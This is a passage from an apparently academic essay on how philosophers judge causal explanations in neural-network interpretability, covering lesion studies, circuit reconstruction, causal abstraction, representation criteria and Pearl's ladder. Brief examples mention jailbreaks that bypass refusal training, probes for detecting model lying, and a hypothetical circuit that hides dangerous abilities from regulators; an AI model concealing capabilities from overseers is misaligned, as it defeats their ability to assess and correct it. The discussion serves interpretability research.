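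In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did something very similar. They simulated all 3,510 switching transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

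| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | 1,565 |

(The numbers add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as the third row might suggest, that there are Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. A good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods from neuroscience, including analysis of the complete wiring diagram, and none produced this description.

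Every lesion result still supports a true causal claim under Woodward's minimal criterion, because forcing one of those transistors on really would stop Donkey Kong from starting. Interventionists can also explain part of what went wrong. Each lesion tried only one alternative value, "stuck on", and the effect, whether a game started, was very coarse. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" also implies that the transistor matters only to that game, which tests on other games would probably refute. But a researcher would not know from these criticisms to look for registers and adders.

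According to Anixneuseis' *Through a glass, darkly*, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux disputed how much the example shows, because such a primitive chip works through its tasks in sequence, whereas a brain does many things at once. He added that neuroscience has succeeded in explaining parts of the visual system. Jonas accepted both points. Neural networks process many things in parallel, as a brain does, but researchers can record and change everything in them, as they can in the chip.

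Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of lesioning one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, and it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 with all its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

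Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of elements and calculated each element's *Shapley value*, which is the average difference it makes when it joins a group of other working elements, taken over the possible orders in which the elements could join. They estimated this from a sample of 1,000 orders. Neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network by this measure. Testing combinations corrected the ranking, which matters wherever components can compensate for one another. But a Shapley value only measures how much an element contributes, so they had to study neuron 0's workings separately to find out what it did.

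Jonas and Kording suggest three things that would have helped: control over the exact code the chip was running, theories about what to look for, and methods that search for hierarchical structure. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) emphasizes theory most, arguing that the study had enough data but lacked a prior account of which structures do which jobs. Researchers have such an account for the equality network, but usually not for a language model. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that it is hard to verify that a method has found the algorithm without a known right answer. It adds that trying to verify this may force researchers to define what they mean by understanding.

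### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think the remedy is to coordinate many methods instead of relying on any single one. They criticise explainable AI for its "divide-and-conquer strategy", which supplies a separate tool for each situation and never shows how a system works as a whole. For example, when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could explain the mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

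Their main case is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, which Chris Olah and colleagues analysed. It spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The investigation went roughly as follows:

1. The team generated images that activate each neuron strongly, and sorted the neurons into families according to what they seemed to detect.
2. They traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. Simple edge filters feed early line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.
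3. They checked that the curve detectors respond to curves in natural images.
4. They used artificial images to test a rival hypothesis, that the neurons detect a few particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill.
5. They set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and compared it with the original on the same images. The responses were very similar.

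Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a *severe test*, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. This is convincing because the rebuilt network copied the organisation that the team had found in the weights in the earlier steps, and a list of important neurons would not have been enough to build it. Similar responses alone would be weaker evidence, since two different algorithms can give the same responses.

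Rabiza describes the same work using three strategies from the philosophy of biology. *Decomposition* divides a system into parts or its task into sub-tasks. *Localisation* assigns each sub-task to a part and requires evidence that the part performs it. *Recomposition* puts the parts back together in a working model. Localisation can easily go wrong, as the editing studies show, because an edit can control a sub-task from a place that doesn't normally perform it. The microprocessor study illustrates a second mistake, which is to ablate parts before having a good decomposition of the task. Recomposition can catch both mistakes, although Rabiza, following earlier mechanists, treats it as optional.

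### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is about the model itself, not a larger system that uses the model.
- It refers to real entities inside the model and not to convenient fictions.
- It gives a continuous causal chain from input to output, without gaps.
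- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

The equality network illustrates the difference. We could explain its answers by saying that it counts the 1s in the input and outputs "same" if the number is even. This rule gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 contain different numbers of 1s and produce exactly the same hidden activations, so the hidden layer doesn't hold the count.

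Several explanations can meet the four conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a list of virtues for ranking them. They begin with a case in which two teams analysed the same task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. Their list includes accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and reliance on general principles. It also includes being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity. Another virtue, *co-explanation*, is how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately:

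log( P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ).

They rate circuits highly on causal detail and falsifiability but poorly on co-explanation and general principles, since researchers usually study each circuit on its own. They are most hopeful about *compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation makes the proof shorter, the guarantee stronger, or both.

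Suppose we want to prove that the equality network is always right when each input is a whole number from 0 to 9. Without an explanation, we have to run all 10,000 inputs. If we know the mechanism, we can check that a is 0 exactly when the first pair is equal (100 cases), do the same for b and the second pair (100 more), and then check the answer for every combination of a and b (another 100). These 300 checks prove the same result because of how the network is organised, with each pair affecting the answer only through its own sum. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

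The ranking also depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model. They also accept that every method relies on assumptions, such as the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that few features are active at once.

### Which requirements interventionism covers

Interventionism already covers several of these requirements. Its minimal criterion defines when a part makes a difference. With Craver's repair, two ordinary causal claims are enough to show that the part belongs to the mechanism. Answering what-if questions also yields the falsifiable predictions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for.

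Activities look harder to cover, since many mechanists think that producing an effect involves more than the effect depending on its cause. This makes little practical difference for neural networks, because the rule for H1 in the causal model both describes exactly what H1 does and gives its value under every intervention on x1 and x2. A full set of such rules also describes the organisation, because it specifies which units each unit depends on.

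The theory can therefore represent a mechanism, but its minimal criterion doesn't require one. A single successful ablation satisfies that criterion no matter how many steps between input and output remain unknown. Woodward's demand for answers to what-if questions goes further, but the rule about counting 1s can meet it if the questions concern only inputs. We also have to ask what-if questions about the intermediate steps to rule out that explanation.

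Interventionism also gives only limited help with finding the right parts. Woodward's criteria for choosing variables can provide reasons to reject a bad decomposition once someone has proposed it, but the curve-detector team had to find a good one by inspecting neurons and following their connections. According to the theory of depth, an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about one system, but not for explaining several of a model's tasks with the same components. Mechanists who value unification have to add that as a separate requirement.

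## Explanations by computation, mathematics and training

Some explanations of a network's behaviour mention none of its components. A researcher might say that the network compares two pairs, that its task has a certain mathematical structure, or that training favoured this behaviour. Such explanations may cite causes outside the network or may not be causal at all.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system. As *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises them, the *computational* level concerns what problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level concerns how it solves it, and the *implementational* level concerns what physically carries out the solution. In *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, Rusanen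 and Lappi say the computational level also covers why a computation suits its task.

At the computational level, the equality network decides whether two pairs show the same relation. Its algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. The network's units and weights implement this algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks. For example, it isn't obvious whether the weight 0.99 belongs to the algorithm or to its implementation.

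### What it takes to implement an algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. They regard an algorithm as a causal model in its own right, with variables that we can overwrite. A system implements the algorithm if two steps lead from the system's causal model to the algorithm's:

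1. A *translation* re-describes the system in new variables without losing information, for example by rotating a space of activations.
2. A *constructive abstraction* groups these variables and ignores some differences within each group.

The result must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the system, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. "Run" computes the value of every variable, and τ converts a state of L into a state of H. We therefore get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and convert the result, or convert the intervention and run the algorithm. The equality network needs no translation to match the simpler model with one variable for each pair, but networks trained on such tasks usually need one.

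Computational explanations often say that a system represents something. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that an internal state R represents a property P in a given task:

- *Information*: R carries information about P.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: R could represent P wrongly.

H1 and H2 together meet all three criteria for the relation between the first two inputs. If we set H1 to 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0, H1 and H2 misrepresent the first two inputs as unequal, and the network gives the wrong answer.

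Whether a state misrepresents something depends on which algorithm we attribute to the network. On the input 1, 0, 0.001, 0, both pairs are unequal, so they have the same relation, but the network outputs "different". If it is comparing relations, it has misrepresented the second pair as equal. If it is checking whether one difference is more than 199 times the other, it has made no mistake. The second algorithm fits the network exactly, so, strictly speaking, it is the one the network implements. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require prioritizing some algorithms over others that may fit better. We might prioritize an algorithm because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats departures from it as errors to correct.

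### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of implementation are trivial, because if implementing a program only requires some mapping from a system's states to the program's states, almost any physical object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts and their causal relations must also match the program's structure.

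In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a stronger result for neural networks. If a network solves a task, is large enough, and has layers that lose almost no information, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a translation under which the network implements that algorithm.

Such translations can be very contrived. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. The first records whether the first pair of inputs is equal but affects nothing else. The second computes the final answer from all four inputs. We can still translate this circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to set "first pair equal?" to yes, we have to overwrite the first variable and also replace the rule for the second, so that it checks only whether x3 equals x4.

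One could exclude this case by allowing only simple translations, such as rotations. Other philosophers accept that a system can easily count as implementing a computation. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that a claim about implementation can still be informative if the context supplies a specific way of regarding the system. A contribution to *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* requires that a computational description help with prediction, explanation or control.

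Geiger and colleagues also accept a permissive definition, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. If we cared about only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more we could want than an algorithm that tells us how to control the system. But we usually also want to know how the system will handle new inputs and how further training will change it. Suppose a child correctly compares the relations within a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, we can predict success with up and down arrows too. A contrived translation gives us no reason to expect that arrows will put the system into the right state. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models handle variants of a task.

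Geiger and colleagues think this goes beyond a purely interventionist theory. Interventionists can account for part of it, because "would the algorithm still fit if we used arrows?" is a question about an intervention on the input. Predicting the effects of further training is harder, because it also requires a theory of how the network learns.

### Computational explanations without causes

Michael Rescorla defends an interventionist view of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a computational explanation is causal on this view if it correctly describes how outputs vary when we intervene on inputs. We can explain the equality network's answers this way without mentioning any units.

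Rusanen and Lappi argue that some computational explanations are not causal. One kind explains a mechanism by its task, for example by saying that a system is wired as it is because it computes a certain quantity. This reverses the usual direction of mechanistic explanation, which explains a whole by its parts. Another kind shows what information a task requires. For example, any system that does the equality task on 0s and 1s, whatever it is made of, must respond to all four inputs, because changing any one of them changes the right answer.

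Critics object that a computational explanation only describes the task. Rusanen and Lappi reply that it can also show how the requirements would change if the task did. For example, if the task concerned only x1 and x2, a system could ignore x3 and x4. They present their view as a non-causal version of Woodward's theory.

Gualtiero Piccinini's position is less clear. Geiger and colleagues list him among those who deny that computational explanation is causal. But Rusanen and Lappi quote his definition of it as a kind of mechanistic explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mechanists tend to equate "mechanistic" with "causal". Piccinini and Craver regard an account that omits the mechanism as at best a sketch of one.

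In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018), Mazviita Chirimuuta argues for non-causal explanations based on *efficient coding*. These explain a feature of the brain by showing that it is an efficient way to process information. According to Chirimuuta, some of them closely resemble non-causal explanations in physics and biology. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* (2024), Brun, Konsman and Polger compare several accounts, including Piccinini's and Chirimuuta's, and find that many, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

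### What mathematics rules out

Marc Lange gives a simple example of mathematical explanation. Nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 is not divisible by three.

We can explain in a similar way why no network without a hidden layer can do the equality task. Such a network would multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant, and answer "different" if the total was above 0. Let S(x1, x2) be this total when x3 and x4 are both 0. Whatever the weights are,

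S(0, 0) + S(1, 1) = S(1, 0) + S(0, 1).

The inputs on the left require the answer "same", so both totals must be 0 or less. The inputs on the right require "different", so both totals must be above 0. The two sides therefore can't be equal, and no choice of weights works.

Woodward's *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018) explores three ways to extend interventionism to such cases. The first keeps what-if questions but doesn't require the answers to describe interventions. The second allows generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. The third drops the what-if requirement where an explanation works by showing that something is irrelevant. The proof fits the second because, although an engineer can add a hidden layer, the link between having one and being able to do the task is mathematical. It also fits the third because it shows that the exact weights are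 irrelevant to the failure.

The bridges of Königsberg are another standard example. The city could have built another bridge, but mathematics determines whether a given arrangement allows a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. Michael Strevens replies that the mathematics merely represents causal structure. His view is plausible for the bridges, and perhaps for a network's connections, but less so for the strawberries.

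Philosophers also disagree about whether a possible intervention always reveals a cause. Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, argues that it does not. Someone could have kept Xanthippe from becoming a widow by knocking the hemlock out of Socrates' hand, but his death did not cause her widowhood, at least in the ordinary sense. Alexander Reutlinger and others instead seek a single theory, not based on interventions, that covers both causal and non-causal explanation. On either view, being able to vary something does not settle whether an explanation is causal.

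### Why networks that add use rotations

*Modular addition* is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on it and found that the models represent numbers as angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adding the angles handles the wrapping automatically. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

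The network can find the combined angle by multiplying sines and cosines of the separate ones:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w is the angle for one step. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. With 30° steps, however, the neighbouring answers score almost as high. Adding a second score based on 150° steps solves this:

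| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

More recent studies find this structure in other networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that each neuron of a two-layer network learned a single step size, or *frequency*. In a model trained on compositional arithmetic, *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that almost perfectly matched the theoretical pattern. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products from the formula above in a model that generates the answer as an image.

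Mathematics helps to explain why rotations are so common. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that if χₖ(x) is the point on a circle that stands for the number x at frequency k, written as a complex number, then

χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c) χₖ(x).

Adding c to any number therefore turns its point by the same angle. A network can compute every sum with a few rotations instead of storing a separate entry for each.

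We can test this explanation by varying the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained a network with 1,024 neurons to add pairs of numbers member by member, with one member wrapping around at 3 and the other at 5. After training, each neuron again had a single frequency, now with a component for each member. We can intervene on the task a network is trained on, but not on the mathematical fact that certain rotations suit certain tasks.

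This fact doesn't fully explain why a trained network uses rotations, since it also holds for networks that have memorised every sum. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that rotations are *sufficient*. It gives each hidden unit a frequency w and random starting angles, and shows that the chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The reason is that, averaged over the starting angles, each unit adds

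(4/(3π²)) cos(2πw(c − a − b)/P)

to the score for answer c, where P is the number at which addition wraps. This is highest when c is the right answer.

Training may not find such a solution. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron does not always settle on a single frequency. An earlier proof that training should favour these solutions assumes at least 4(P − 1) neurons, or 448 if P is 113. So the mathematics explains the rotations only when combined with facts about the network's size and training.

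A causal account of one network's internals would explain how it got 2 from 9 and 5, and the mathematics would add little to that explanation. But the causal account would not explain why networks with different designs and starting weights also use rotations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds a common abstract algorithm even in networks whose circuits look different, so this regularity can hold across different mechanisms.

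The same mathematics can explain some of the regular shapes that features form, such as the loop that Wurgaft and colleagues found in the activations for the seven days of the week. If the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how far apart the days are in the week, and decreases with distance, then the days must form a regular heptagon when plotted along the two directions in which the activations vary most. If the training text treated weekends very differently from weekdays, we would expect a less regular shape, and researchers could test this by rewriting the text.

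### What the best predictor would do

We can sometimes predict what a language model will do from the task of predicting the next word. Suppose that a certain word follows a passage with frequency q in the training text, and that the model gives it probability p. The usual training loss is then, on average,

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text, including the frequency of mistakes.

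Suppose nine in ten authors of arithmetic exercises never make a mistake, and the rest get half their sums wrong. The best predictor assigns a 5% probability to the first sum being wrong. If the text contains a wrong sum, its author must be careless, so the probability that the next sum is wrong rises to 50%. If a model is close to the best predictor, we can predict that it will make more mistakes after seeing one, without knowing anything about its circuits.

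In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues used similar reasoning to look for weaknesses in language models. GPT-4, then a leading model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. A perfect decoder would have no such gap, because the cipher fully determines the answer. Relying on what is probable makes sense only for a predictor that is uncertain about the decoding, and the task alone doesn't determine how uncertain GPT-4 would be. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes an approach that accounts for such limits by weighing how well a strategy works against how much computation it needs. This approach can be used to work out, for example, how many extra tokens a model should generate before answering.

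In the arithmetic example, we could vary the share of careless authors, or we could change the loss. If the loss counted only whether the model's top guess was right, the best predictor would always give the correct answer to the first sum. Both changes are interventions on training, but mathematics determines which predictor is best under each loss.

If two models both come close to the best predictor, the task explains this behaviour in both, and the differences between their circuits don't matter to it. We need to know more about the models to explain where they fall short of the best predictor. Geiger and colleagues mention theorems showing that certain kinds of successful behaviour require a corresponding structure inside the system. These theorems could justify looking for a variable that tracks whether the author is careless, but they don't specify where it is or what form it takes.

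### What training explains

The claim that a component exists because it lowered the loss is about past causes, although it may sound like a claim about the component's purpose. Researchers can intervene on the training data, the loss and the starting weights, and see whether the component still develops.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), for example, trained a network on modular addition with P = 20, encoding the numbers with a pattern made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last. Explaining this order by the waves' strengths supports the claim that if the researchers had made the third wave the strongest, the network would have learned it first. The starting weights can matter too. According to *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, recent theory holds that a neuron's frequencies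 compete during training, and that their initial strengths and alignment influence which one wins.

Sometimes many training runs produce much the same network. Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that explanations of outcomes that can be reached by many routes are not causal, because they do not trace any particular route. For instance, natural selection can lead a population to equal numbers of males and females through many sequences of births. Interventionists reply that we can still ask what the outcome depends on. If one sex took more parental investment to produce, the balance would shift, so parental investment is a cause. In the same way, the choice of training task can be a cause of a network's rotations even if the exact sequence of weight updates hardly matters.

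However, not everything in a trained network is there because it lowered the loss. Suppose training on the sixteen inputs had produced the equality network with the extra unit K. Since K is 0 on all sixteen, it could not have lowered the loss in its final form. If the loss counted only wrong answers, the weight 0.99 would also need another explanation, because many other values work just as well on those inputs.

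Ablating H1 in the trained network would show that H1 lowers the loss now, but H1 might have developed for another reason. A better test would be to repeat the training while blocking H1's effect on the output. If H1 still came to detect first pairs of the form 1, 0, its contribution to lowering the loss could not be the reason it developed that way.

If we already have a network's weights and input, its training history adds nothing to an explanation of a particular output, because two networks with identical weights behave identically however they were trained. But a complete account of the weights does not explain why training produced them. In the example with three waves, it would show how the finished network uses each wave, but not why the network learned the strongest one first.

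## How philosophers and methodologists judge interpretability's causal claims

Most interpretability papers make claims about a trained network, for example that it represents the state of a game or that a circuit produces a behaviour. Philosophers who have assessed such claims mostly agree that interventions are the right kind of evidence, but they want more evidence than a changed output. Some methodologists think researchers often claim more than their interventions support.

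### Interventions and test scores

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, reveal little about how a model works. Questions and answers can leak into the training data, and a test designed for people may measure something else in a model. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone understands another person's false belief. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories that still required the same understanding, the model did much worse. Different mechanisms can produce the same score, so Millière and Buckner want evidence about the mechanism itself. They turn to interventions because probes show only that information is present.

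One of their examples is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs. The model was given lists of moves, but no rules or picture of the board, and it learned to suggest legal moves. A nonlinear probe could recover the board from the model's activations, and when the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the model's suggestions changed accordingly. Millière and Buckner consider this tentative evidence that transformers can, at least in toy domains, acquire a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation they are dealing with.

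Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Li's team needed a nonlinear probe to recover colour because it depends on ownership and turn in combination, whereas a linear probe can recover ownership. Li's edits had still worked, but on any single turn the two descriptions divide the discs in the same way, so a successful edit to one position did not show that the team had chosen the right variables.

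Belinda Li and colleagues studied a model using text closer to ordinary language. They took two texts about beakers of coloured liquid, each text ending with a different beaker empty. They combined the model's activations from the two texts so that both beakers should count as empty, a situation neither text described. After this edit, the model's continuations fitted that situation more often, though not always. The same edit had no such effect in a network with random weights, which suggests that the edit itself did not supply the answer.

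Millière and Buckner admit that these results may not extend far. The Othello network isn't a language model, and networks often rely on shortcuts as long as they work. A language model will acquire a world model only if its training text contains enough information and a world model helps it predict the next word. They also noted in 2024 that nobody had published intervention studies of the most capable models, partly because companies keep the weights secret. Anthropic has since published such studies of its own models, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the weights.

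### Harding's tests for representation

Changing an activation and seeing a sensible change in the output does not yet show what the activation represents. Millière and Buckner borrow three criteria from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues use the same three. Harding's contribution is to turn these criteria into experiments.

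Suppose the language model BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". We suspect that some activations represent "man" as singular. They meet the information criterion if a probe can use them to predict the noun's number in new sentences. To test the use criterion, we must edit the activations so that they carry less information about number, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

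The use test is difficult because we don't know how the later layers read the number. Harding grants that we can fully describe those layers' low-level computations, but argues that we learn little from this about how they handle properties such as number. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An edit counts as removing information only if it makes every plausible, successful probe less certain. For instance, an edit that lowers the probability a probe gives "singular" from 90% to 50% raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If BERT uses this information, it should then assign "waves" and "wave" about equal probability.

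The result depends on which probes are plausible. Harding suggests linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but leaves both restrictions open to revision. If the later layers decode grammatical number nonlinearly, an edit could make every linear probe fail without removing the information. The edit must also preserve other information, such as which noun is the subject, because losing it could cause the same mistake.

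This second problem affects *iterative nullspace projection*, a method that Millière and Buckner recommend. The method trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until linear probes fail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report Harding's objection that the method cannot distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. The removed directions may also carry properties that merely correlate with the one of interest.

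Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, and that tying representation to a particular task makes it less useful for explaining behaviour in general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief, finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. Harding includes it because researchers also want to explain a model's failures. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation requires a state that can be wrong, and we could test it by editing the state towards "noun" and checking whether BERT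 then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

Misrepresentation also seems to require a task. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a system that responds to face-like objects as it does to faces. We can call this a misrepresentation if we assume that the system's task concerns faces. Without some assumption about what the information is for, the response could just as well represent "face or face-like object". Dropping the task requirement would therefore make representation more general but its content less definite.

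### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They argue that interpretability researchers often write as if a network had a single true set of parts. On that assumption, it is alarming when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several. Biologists, by comparison, study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which of these is the real mechanism.

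This agrees with proportionality, since several levels of detail can display the same dependence. But some anomalies are still errors. A feature labelled "starts with S" that does not activate on "short" is mislabelled, whatever the researcher's purpose.

They also distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. An intervention changes the vehicle, so its success does not establish that the researchers have named the content correctly.

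In research on lying, a philosophical objection led to a better experiment. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it appropriately. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the directions they found in the activations, to check whether those directions affected the model's answers.

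A correct causal account can still leave some questions open. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. A detector might label both "deceptive" because both conceal information. They differ in who has a right to the information, which researchers cannot discover by patching activations.

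### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. They use Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses its safety training.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
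|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | When a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

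They then compare what three common methods are meant to show with what they do show. Researchers may hope that a sparse autoencoder finds a unique set of concepts, but a good score shows only that it found a sparse way to reconstruct the activations. An automatic description of a feature is supposed to name the concept the feature stands for, but the usual test checks whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Both results are evidence of association. Circuit discovery reaches the second rung, because ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but this doesn't rule out other circuits that could produce the same behaviour.

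### Can we check a counterfactual in a network?

Joshi and colleagues also maintain that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Pearl's recipe for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Infer from what happened the unobserved factors that produced it.
2. Change the variable of interest.
3. Work out the result with those unobserved factors held fixed.

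They argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that the others need a structural causal model, which patching does not provide.

This is an obstacle in the case of a patient who took a drug and recovered. A trial can show how many people recover with and without the drug, but whether this patient would have recovered without it depends on facts about the patient that nobody recorded. A network has no such hidden facts, because its weights and input determine every activation. The first step therefore requires no inference, and running the program carries out the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats a network together with its inputs as a structural causal model.

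Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those for the Colosseum. We can find out by running the same prompt again, copying in those activations at layer 5 and letting the model finish its computation. If the model picks words at random, we also have to reuse the same random numbers or compare probabilities instead. Joshi and colleagues describe necessity similarly, as the claim that setting a component to zero would have changed the output on a particular input. We can check this with a single ablation on that input.

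They are right that an average effect does not answer such a question. Setting H1 to zero changes the equality network's answer on 4 of its 16 inputs, but that proportion does not show whether H1 mattered on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. However, researchers have the results of the individual runs before they average them.

Their warning applies more strongly to counterfactuals about concepts. Suppose we ask whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful. Many different activations might count as recognising this, and the answer might depend on which one we choose. We also have to specify what stays fixed. In the backup network, for example, the effect of removing A depends on whether we let B respond, so these are two different questions, though both are easy to check.

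In another version of the abstract, Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples" and say these are often unverifiable in current studies. Whether such predictions hold is a question about how far a finding generalises, which can't be answered by rerunning an old prompt. Pearl's third rung, however, is not about generalisation.

### How often do papers overstate their evidence?

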